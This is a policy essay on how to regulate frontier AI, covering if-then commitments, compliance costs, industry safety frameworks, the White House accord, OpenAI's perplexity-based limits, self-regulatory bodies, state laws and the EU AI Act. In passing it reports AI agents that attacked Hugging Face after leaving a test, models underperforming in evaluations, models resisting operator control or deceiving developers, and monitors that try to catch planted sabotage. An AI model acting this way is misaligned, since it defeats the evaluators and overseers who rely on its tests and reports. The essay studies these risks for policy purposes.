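An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific precaution if specific evidence appears. To write one, a developer or government specifies a dangerous ability, a test for it, a result that triggers action, and the action. The capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks work this way. People who disagree about when AI will reach a given threshold, or whether it ever will, can accept the same commitment because it requires little of them until the evidence appears.

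In the model, preparation lowers *q*. For the danger that is equally likely to strike at any time in the next five years, waiting costs 13.4 on average if legislators start from nothing and need 18 months. If they spend 1 on preparing a rule that can start within a month, *q* falls to about 0.017 and the total average cost is 3.6, compared with 10 for acting now.

A prepared rule works only if its test reliably detects danger. If a missed danger always does its full harm, the prepared rule is worse than acting now once the test misses more than about 17% of real dangers. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, so misses are a serious possibility. In 2025, several developers added safeguards without waiting for proof because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons.

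A badly chosen trigger can also miss a danger that has already appeared. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. But it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

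Other triggers set such a high bar that the government might act too late. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill under which the government could ask a judge to block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no AI incident disclosed so far has done that much harm. The government could act before the harm happened if it persuaded a judge that the harm was close. This requirement protects companies from arbitrary orders but makes the government more likely to miss dangers.

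Expiry clauses address the opposite mistake, keeping a rule after it has stopped being useful. The law lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so its supporters must make their case again with newer evidence. In the model, this reduces the chance of losing another 10 to a rule against a danger that isn't real.

American experience with expiry dates is mixed. Congress gave several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then renewed them repeatedly until some lapsed in 2020. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons expired after ten years, while researchers were still arguing about its effects. An expiry date makes legislators revisit a law, but they can still ignore the evidence, and companies that dislike a rule may try to wait for it to expire. For AI, expiry dates would make most sense for technical definitions and limits on what models may do, but not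 for incident reporting, since legislators will need the reports when they decide whether to renew the other rules.

### What compliance costs

The European Commission estimated in 2021 that its proposed AI law would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance could add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs come to about 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, estimated the same year that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small company with a high-risk system might spend up to €400,000.

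Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels institute whose work was the basis for many of these figures, objected that the think tank had treated a worst case as typical. They said most AI systems would not be high-risk, and many companies already did some of what the law would require. The larger estimate is therefore a poor guide to the average cost, though a small company with no quality controls could still face a large bill. Both estimates were made before companies had to comply. They were also made before legislators added the duties for general-purpose models, so they are more relevant to recruitment software than to frontier models.

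The cost to a frontier developer depends mainly on staff and delay. A company that hired 50 people at $400,000 each to comply with a law would spend $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but 0.1% for one that takes in $20 billion. Casper and colleagues point out that the largest developers have already promised to carry out many of the more expensive measures, such as risk assessments, so the extra cost may be lower still.

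The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the U.S. federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Its chief economist expects about $561 billion of that to come from tax revenue generated by faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of very little use for judging the cost of a safety law that applies to a few frontier developers.

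### Investment after the GDPR

Economists have better evidence on an earlier European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. They found that the number of European deals fell by 17.6% relative to American ones, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied about four million apps in Google's store. They estimated that the law caused about a third of the apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

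These large effects support Thierer's worry about products that nobody gets to see. But the early investment figures cover only a few months, when some investors may just have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. In the app study, lost products were also easier to count than gains in privacy.

The GDPR resembles the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which reach many ordinary firms, more than it resembles a frontier safety law. It applies to almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data, including one-person app developers, and it restricts the way many of them make money. California's frontier law places its main duties on a few companies with large revenues and does not stop them from selling anything. Even a narrow frontier law could discourage investment if it gave officials wide discretion over releases, because investors would have to guess whether a finished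 model could go on sale.

In another GDPR study, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15% after the law took effect, while concentration among those vendors rose by 17%. Websites tended to keep Google and drop smaller firms. AI rules could protect incumbents in the same way if businesses decided that buying from the largest developers was the safest way to comply. An exemption for small developers would not prevent this, because the caution would come from their customers.

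### Small and open-weight developers

A revenue threshold protects most start-ups from direct costs. Anthropic would apply federal rules only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. Unlike California's revenue test, the spending test would cover a rich laboratory that had not yet sold much.

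Open-weight developers have a different problem, because they cannot do some things that safety rules might require. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a customer or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do none of this. A duty to monitor all users or shut down every copy would therefore amount to a ban on open-weight releases, even if closed developers could comply cheaply.

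That would be a serious loss to researchers and small companies, which use open-weight models because they can study and adapt them cheaply. But a mistake with such a model is harder to correct. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall the model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. Testing before release is the most sensible duty here, because any developer can do it and can still decide not to release the model. Legislators could limit shutdown duties to copies that the developer controls. They would also have to decide who is responsible after someone else modifies a model. SB 1047 would have treated a modified version as a new covered model only if the person modifying it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. At the prices assumed above, that would cost about $42 million, far more than most small companies could spend.

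### Would rules cost America its lead?

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026, independent assessments put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the best closed American models. A one-month delay would use up between an eighth and a third of that lead.

A law can delay releases without the delay growing over time. Suppose an American developer finishes models in January, May and September, and a new law requires a month of testing before each release. The models come out in February, June and October. Every release is one month late, however many follow, as long as engineers work on the next model during the tests. If the law instead makes each model take a month longer to build, the models come out in February, July and December, and the delay grows from one month to three. Eight such models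 would use up an eight-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace.

Leading companies might not keep their lead, because the companies behind them often learn from their releases. Testing can also cost more than the model implies if a company needs the revenue from one AI system to pay for the next. Still, Zuckerberg's objection to a month's delay applies far more to a limit on the pace of development than to a fixed period of testing, and hardly at all to incident reporting.

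China has had binding AI rules since March 2022, when its regulations on recommendation algorithms took effect. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023 and on generative AI services in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration and carry out a security assessment. Generative AI services must also uphold "core socialist values". Chinese companies therefore face more state control over what they release to the public than American companies do.

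China's rules did not stop its AI companies from catching up. DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model, in January 2025, 17 months after the generative AI rules took effect, and Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have since built frontier systems too. This is good evidence against the claim that any binding rule will ruin a country's AI industry, but weaker evidence about rules for catastrophic risks. The Chinese measures deal mainly with content and do not cover research that a company keeps from the public, so they would not have slowed training much. Nobody knows how quickly the companies would have advanced without the rules.

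Safety rules are only one influence on the gap between American and Chinese AI. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, according to figures that Prabhakar and colleagues cite. The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties pushed for stricter controls in the annual defence bill in November 2026. Congress could use such controls to protect some of the American lead while requiring American developers to test their models.

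## Rules written by the industry

Frontier developers are obvious candidates to write AI safety rules because they know more about their models than anyone else does. For example, OpenAI has tracked one measure of its models' progress for years, but outsiders saw the figures only in November 2026, so legislators could not have used them in a rule before then. A developer can also test a model during training, long before officials or customers have access to it.

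Companies can also act faster than legislatures. Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has already begun working with the embedded evaluators it promised in September. The first audits under the Illinois law will not start until 2028.

None of this makes a company impartial. A developer that knows its models well also knows which rules it could pass without changing anything.

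### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can spread good practices, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When engineers join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can copy published safety research directly.

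The history of safety frameworks partly fits this account. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government's request before the Bletchley summit also put pressure on companies to publish. Amodei's evidence about recruits is his own recollection, and he stands to gain if people accept a theory in which Anthropic's success is good for everyone.

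Recruits can reward only the practices they know about, and rivals will probably copy the easiest ones first. Publishing a policy takes little effort, but a few more good job applicants would not make up for a long delay to a finished model. Amodei himself wants legislation for some of the most burdensome measures, including limits on speed. He also admits to a tension in his strategy, because a leading company has the most influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

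### How a safety framework works

Google DeepMind's framework is a useful example. Google had reached version 3.1 by June 2026, but the first version, which Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, describe, shows the basic steps most simply. Here they are for biological weapons:

1. **Danger.** Researchers work out how a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone with little training to make a dangerous virus.
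2. **Threshold.** They estimate the least ability a model would need to play a part in that harm. Google calls this a Critical Capability Level.
3. **Test.** The company regularly runs "early warning evaluations", which should show that a model is approaching the threshold before it gets there.
4. **Safeguard.** If a model sets off the warning, the company draws on two kinds of protection. Security measures make the model harder to steal, and deployment measures, such as filters, make it harder to misuse.
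5. **Decision.** Managers decide how to apply the safeguards and whether to release the model, taking into account its benefits as well as its risks.

How often a company tests its models affects how much time it has to prepare. Suppose a company has a biology test with 100 questions, and sets the critical level at 80 correct answers and the warning level at 60. A model gets 50 right in January and improves by five a month. With monthly tests, the company gets its warning in March and has four months to prepare before the model reaches 80 in July. If the company tests only in January and July, it gets the warning when the model has already reached the critical level.

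In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed its early warning threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. The company began preparing safeguards.

The arrangement's weakness is that one company takes all five steps. It can choose an easy test or a high threshold, and its managers may weigh benefits against risks, so even a model that exceeds the threshold might go on sale. The safeguards in Google's first version dealt mainly with thieves and malicious users. Those kinds of safeguards would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving their test in July, because nobody stole the model and no customer was using it. Later versions also address models that resist their operators' control.

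### From promises to an accord

Companies have also agreed on rules jointly, usually at a government's request. In September 2023, eight companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined the seven original signatories of the Biden administration's voluntary commitments, as The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported. The commitments did not specify a test result that would require a company to hold back a model.

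In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. But each company chose its own definition of "intolerable", and the companies have a mixed record of keeping these promises.

President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that any problems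 are fixed.

According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it installed a filter designed to stop only half of all dangerous requests, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter was working as intended.

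Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or a single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, so they may fill these gaps later. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by involving auditors and making board members responsible. It is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one important way, because its four layers have no threshold at which a company must stop.

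Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. A signatory could ignore it without breaking the law, though one that told customers it was complying might face a claim for deceiving them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Those who signed accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. For now, Trump seems happy with what he called "tremendous self-policing", as ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* reported.

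### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Two months after the accord, on 30 November, OpenAI proposed a more ambitious joint rule. Sam Altman wrote the proposal with Greg Brockman, the company's president, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They want limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even an AI that shared human aims perfectly might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The proposal would limit how intelligent AI may become at each stage, whereas Amodei wants to limit how fast it improves.

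OpenAI suggests perplexity, used alongside other tests, as the most promising way to define the thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for the measure eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the *N* tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then:

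log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

For example, a model that gave two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 would have a log-perplexity of 1.04. Its perplexity would be e^1.04, or about 2.8, which is the uncertainty of a choice between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

The table shows some of the scores that OpenAI disclosed, including those in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The third column converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

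| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent upgraded model | About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have brought large and surprising gains in ability. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is the best argument for a limit based on perplexity. A safety framework covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of, while a general limit could make developers stop and investigate before they build models with unfamiliar abilities. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods,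 which a limit on computing power would miss.

However, perplexity does not measure other kinds of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Between the two releases, OpenAI improved its models mainly through further training that taught them to reason. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would not have stopped any of that progress. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without improving its perplexity.

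Different companies' scores are also hard to compare, an objection Microsoft's AI chief has raised, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If one company's tokens were twice as long as another's, its log-perplexity would be about twice as high for equally good predictions of the same text. An evaluator could correct for this by measuring the score per character. Cheating would be harder to prevent. A company close to the limit could make its model look less capable by testing it on unusually difficult text, so someone independent would have to choose the text and keep it secret.

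Perplexity also doesn't show how intelligent a model is relative to people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at this task than even fairly small models of the time. Developers would have passed a limit set at human performance on it years ago.

For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other AI systems to check that reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to tamper with records. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki gives a successor to this kind of monitoring as an example of a suitable milestone.

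The proposal contains no numbers and does not name an enforcer. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, had criticized Pachocki's version for not specifying the milestone or who would verify it. A usable rule might forbid developers to train a model with a score below 0.70 until their monitors could catch 95 out of 100 planted attempts at sabotage, and name a body to run the tests. Until OpenAI and its rivals agree on details like these, the rule is too vague for a developer to break. Altman himself called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

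### When competitors agree to slow down

An agreement with definite limits might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a joint promise to develop AI more slowly raises significant problems under the act because it can look like competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation.

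Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the parent of xAI's models, on 18 September. They claim that the companies made an illegal deal to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, they cite rival executives' public replies agreeing with Amodei's September essay and the July statement by AI employees. They object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

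The lawsuit has some weaknesses. The plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement, and executives' praise for the same essay does not necessarily show that they did. The July statement asked for government action, and American law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together. Companies may also share safety research or agree on how to test a model without agreeing to delay it.

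If the companies made a firm deal, they could not rely on good intentions as a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument, reasoning that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. AI companies that agreed to delay their models for safety would have to explain why their case was different.

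The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. Courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition. If the venture has notified the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for a pacing agreement. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement" (2026).

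Altman is probably right about shared tests and outside evaluators. A binding limit on development is different because antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree to one privately, even though the prisoner's dilemma between them gives each a reason to want it. The companies could draft the limit, but they would be much safer if a legislature or regulator then adopted it.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

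A self-regulatory organisation can combine industry expertise with government authority. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe the best-known American example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), as an industry-funded body that oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

FINRA charges its member firms fees that depend partly on their revenue, their number of brokers and their trading. Its board has more representatives of the public than of the industry. FINRA writes rules for its members, but most of these rules need the SEC's approval. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks them. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that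 it expels generally has to give up that business.

Two leading proposals to adapt this model to AI came from Google within three weeks of each other. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published in June, calls for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body with a stronger role in testing.

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models for deception and for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology. Companies would help develop the tests until the body had the staff to write its own, which it would keep secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, whether foreign or American, open or closed,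 would have to pass them before release in the United States. Less capable models would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Hassabis hoped to have it running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

Google's FARO would begin with companies' own policies. Each developer would publish a safety framework and, before releasing a materially new model, attest that it had followed the framework. Once a year, independent auditors would check whether the attestation was true and report confidentially to FARO, after giving the company a chance to correct problems. Auditors might also test the models, but only after FARO had adopted common standards. A company could therefore pass the early audits by following a weak framework. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*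 (Walker, 2026) describes the audits as voluntary.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's standards body | Google's FARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules or tests? | FINRA, usually with SEC approval | The body, at first in consultation with developers | Each developer at first; FARO later, with federal experts |
| Who can block a firm or model? | FINRA can suspend or expel firms | Nobody at first; later, models must pass the body's tests | No explicit power to block a release; developers certify themselves |
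| Who hears appeals? | A FINRA council, then the SEC, then a federal court | Not specified | Not specified |

Pielemeier and colleagues also interpret Google's plan as certification, not a discretionary power to block models. Google wants a government agency to supervise FARO, with an ultimate veto over it, but has not explained how the agency would use that veto on a particular model. Hassabis's plan is stronger because failing a test would eventually keep a model off the market. During the voluntary stage, however, "up to 30 days" could mean one day, and a developer could release a model that had done badly in testing.

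Both plans need an appeals process. Tests sometimes give wrong results, and a developer delayed several months by a mistake could lose its lead over its rivals. Judges may also require government review. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the court thought a private body probably could not make such a decision alone. A private AI body that blocked a model without government review might face the same challenge.

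The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which Google also cites, is a precedent for Hassabis's path from voluntary to compulsory rules. Its standards for power grids were voluntary when a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada in August 2003. Congress provided for enforceable standards in 2005, and the first took effect in the United States in 2007. The industry's experts had rules ready for the government to adopt, but the rules became compulsory only after the blackout, nearly four years later.

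Many critics expect the largest companies to control any such body. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, points out that the regulated companies would help to fund FARO, provide much of its knowledge and sit on its board. Google also wants the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". Gondwe warns that this could make a cautious decision look like a threat to the country. Barry Adams, a search consultant, told Press Gazette for *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* that the plan would let Google influence regulation before it arrived.

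The comparison with FINRA strengthens this objection. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them, but an AI body might have only six. If two of them paid 60% of its budget and could leave whenever they liked, its directors would hesitate to fail one of their models. The largest developers could also write tests that suited their own methods. For example, Hassabis wants models to produce reasoning that people can read. That may be a good safety rule, but it would burden a newcomer with a different kind of model more than a company whose models already did this.

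Hassabis partly answers the objection by proposing a board with a majority of independent members and seats for open-source developers. Congress could go further by making membership and fees compulsory. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Google lists as another model, separates funding from control. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals had discredited the profession's own supervision. Companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees, but the SEC appoints its five members, and no more than two may be certified public accountants.

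Government appointments also carry political risks. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. A president who appointed every board member could favour one developer over another, much as the largest developers could if they chose the board. Fixed, staggered terms would make this harder, as long as the president could not dismiss members at will.

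## Rules written by governments

The main argument for letting governments write the rules is that a developer can decline to join a voluntary scheme, as Microsoft did with the White House accord, but cannot opt out of a statute. David Robinson, a safety leader at OpenAI until he resigned this autumn, called the accord "no substitute for hard law", according to Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026). Amodei welcomed the accord but thinks that one company breaking its promises is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

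Voters can also remove legislators who write a bad law, but they can't remove a company's board. Isabelle Freiling, a communication researcher at the University of Utah, told the local broadcaster KSL that public debate would give AI rules legitimacy, and that nobody would let Exxon decide how to regulate oil. But voters do not choose most of the officials who apply a law. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. His remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan website, but the objection is reasonable.

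How much it matters depends on which powers the officials get. The table compares four designs.

| Design | What triggers a duty | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| State disclosure laws | Training a frontier model; the heaviest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue | State officials; in Illinois, independent auditors too | Fines of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
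| An agency with power to block (Amodei's proposal) | Starting to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as releasing it | Agencies or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | The government can stop training or deployment |
| EU AI Act | Putting a general-purpose model on the EU market | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
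| Testing institutes | The developer's agreement to be tested | The institute's staff | None |

### Three state disclosure laws

California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to explain how they deal with catastrophic risks, but not to get a licence before releasing a model. California's SB 53 requires the companies it covers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

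New York's RAISE Act copies much of California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires them to describe their safety measures "in detail", while California requires them to describe only their approach. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to supervise developers, who pay for it.

The New York legislature had passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In negotiations, Governor Kathy Hochul got the ban removed and the maximum fines cut to $1 million and $3 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose 0.015% of it to a $3 million fine. The law therefore has to work mainly through publicity and through executives' discomfort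 at having to sign statements that a court may later read.

Both states define critical incidents narrowly. Under the New York law, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation. The July attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the attack.

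Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual audit by an independent auditor. Suppose a framework promises that the company will test every model for help with biological weapons before any employee uses it. Officials in California can read the promise and whatever summary of the results the company sends them, while an auditor can ask when the test was run and when employees first used the model. The auditor still depends on the company for its fee, and as with the White House accord, a company could pass by making a weak promise and keeping it.

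### Amodei's five principles

In aviation and medicine, a company has to persuade the government that a new product is safe before selling it. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified the design. An American drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration accepts the evidence that it is safe and effective.

Amodei used to ask mainly for transparency laws, which he saw as a way to keep options open. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reports that by June 2026 he thought the risks had become concrete enough for binding rules, and that he cited the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs as examples to follow. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a deployment because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research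 that could speed up the other three. He also asked for safeguards against political favouritism.

On 30 November he extended this to what happens inside companies. His essay sets out five principles for a federal law, which *Anthropic CEO'su Amodei, yapay zeka mevzuatı için 5 ilke*, a Turkish news report, and InfoCom both describe:

1. A developer would assess the risks each time it started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It would also have to tell the public about serious incidents involving the model.
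2. Government agencies, or private bodies that they license, would run compulsory tests. The government could block any model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators, who would judge whether its safety practices were adequate and whether they worked as the company described. Amodei suggests banking supervision as a model, since bank examiners already have similar legal powers.
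4. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new frontier model to help build its successors.
5. The government could stop a model's training or deployment if its abilities passed certain thresholds without matching progress in safeguards.

The first principle would have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because it applies before a release. The second is weaker than drug regulation in one respect, because a model goes on sale if an agency that can only block it does nothing, whereas a medicine stays off the market until the drug agency approves it. An understaffed regulator would therefore delay safe medicines but let unsafe models through.

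The fifth principle is the hardest to turn into a rule, because abilities and safeguards have no common unit. If a model's score on a hacking test doubled while its monitors went from catching 90% of planted sabotage attempts to catching 95%, officials could reasonably disagree about whether the safeguards had kept pace.

According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction under control, and would let regulators extend the wait. To see how the wait would work, suppose a company takes 120 days to build a model's first successor, and each later successor takes three-quarters as long as the one before because better models do more of the work.

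| Wait before each model may help build the next | Time until the tenth successor | Time for the tenth successor alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 453 days | 9 days |
| 14 days | 593 days | 23 days |
| 60 days | 1,053 days | 69 days |
| 90 days | 1,353 days | 99 days |

A 90-day wait always gives testers at least 90 days, whereas without one, new models eventually arrive faster than anyone can test them. The example assumes that work stops during the wait, but engineers could carry on with the previous model. A company might also release many small updates and claim that none of them was a new model, so the law would need to define "new model" carefully.

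Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. Freedom Bunker reports that safety research is exempt, which makes sense because researchers need to study a new model early. But the exemption leaves a gap, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can improve both its safety and its usefulness. On the third principle, six METR researchers have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

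If American companies have to wait with every generation of AI, they could lose more and more time relative to Chinese ones. Amodei therefore supports three export bills to slow China down too, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*.

The principles go well beyond the bill Anthropic had privately given lawmakers. That draft sets the high bar described earlier for blocking a model, and New York uses nearly the same casualty and damage figures to define the risks a developer must describe. An evaluator who foresaw harm on that scale would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to convince a federal judge in Washington to block the model. No other agency could order a model off the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill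 only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

The draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill after criticism. Until it does, legislators have legal text for only the weaker of the two versions of what Anthropic wants.

### Europe's AI Act and its code of practice

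The EU's AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than a certain amount of compute, its maker must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act leaves the details of compliance to the code of practice.

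In September 2024 the Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. They worked in four groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including companies, academics and campaigners, and the leading developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and revised them after each round of comments. They missed their May deadline and finished on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

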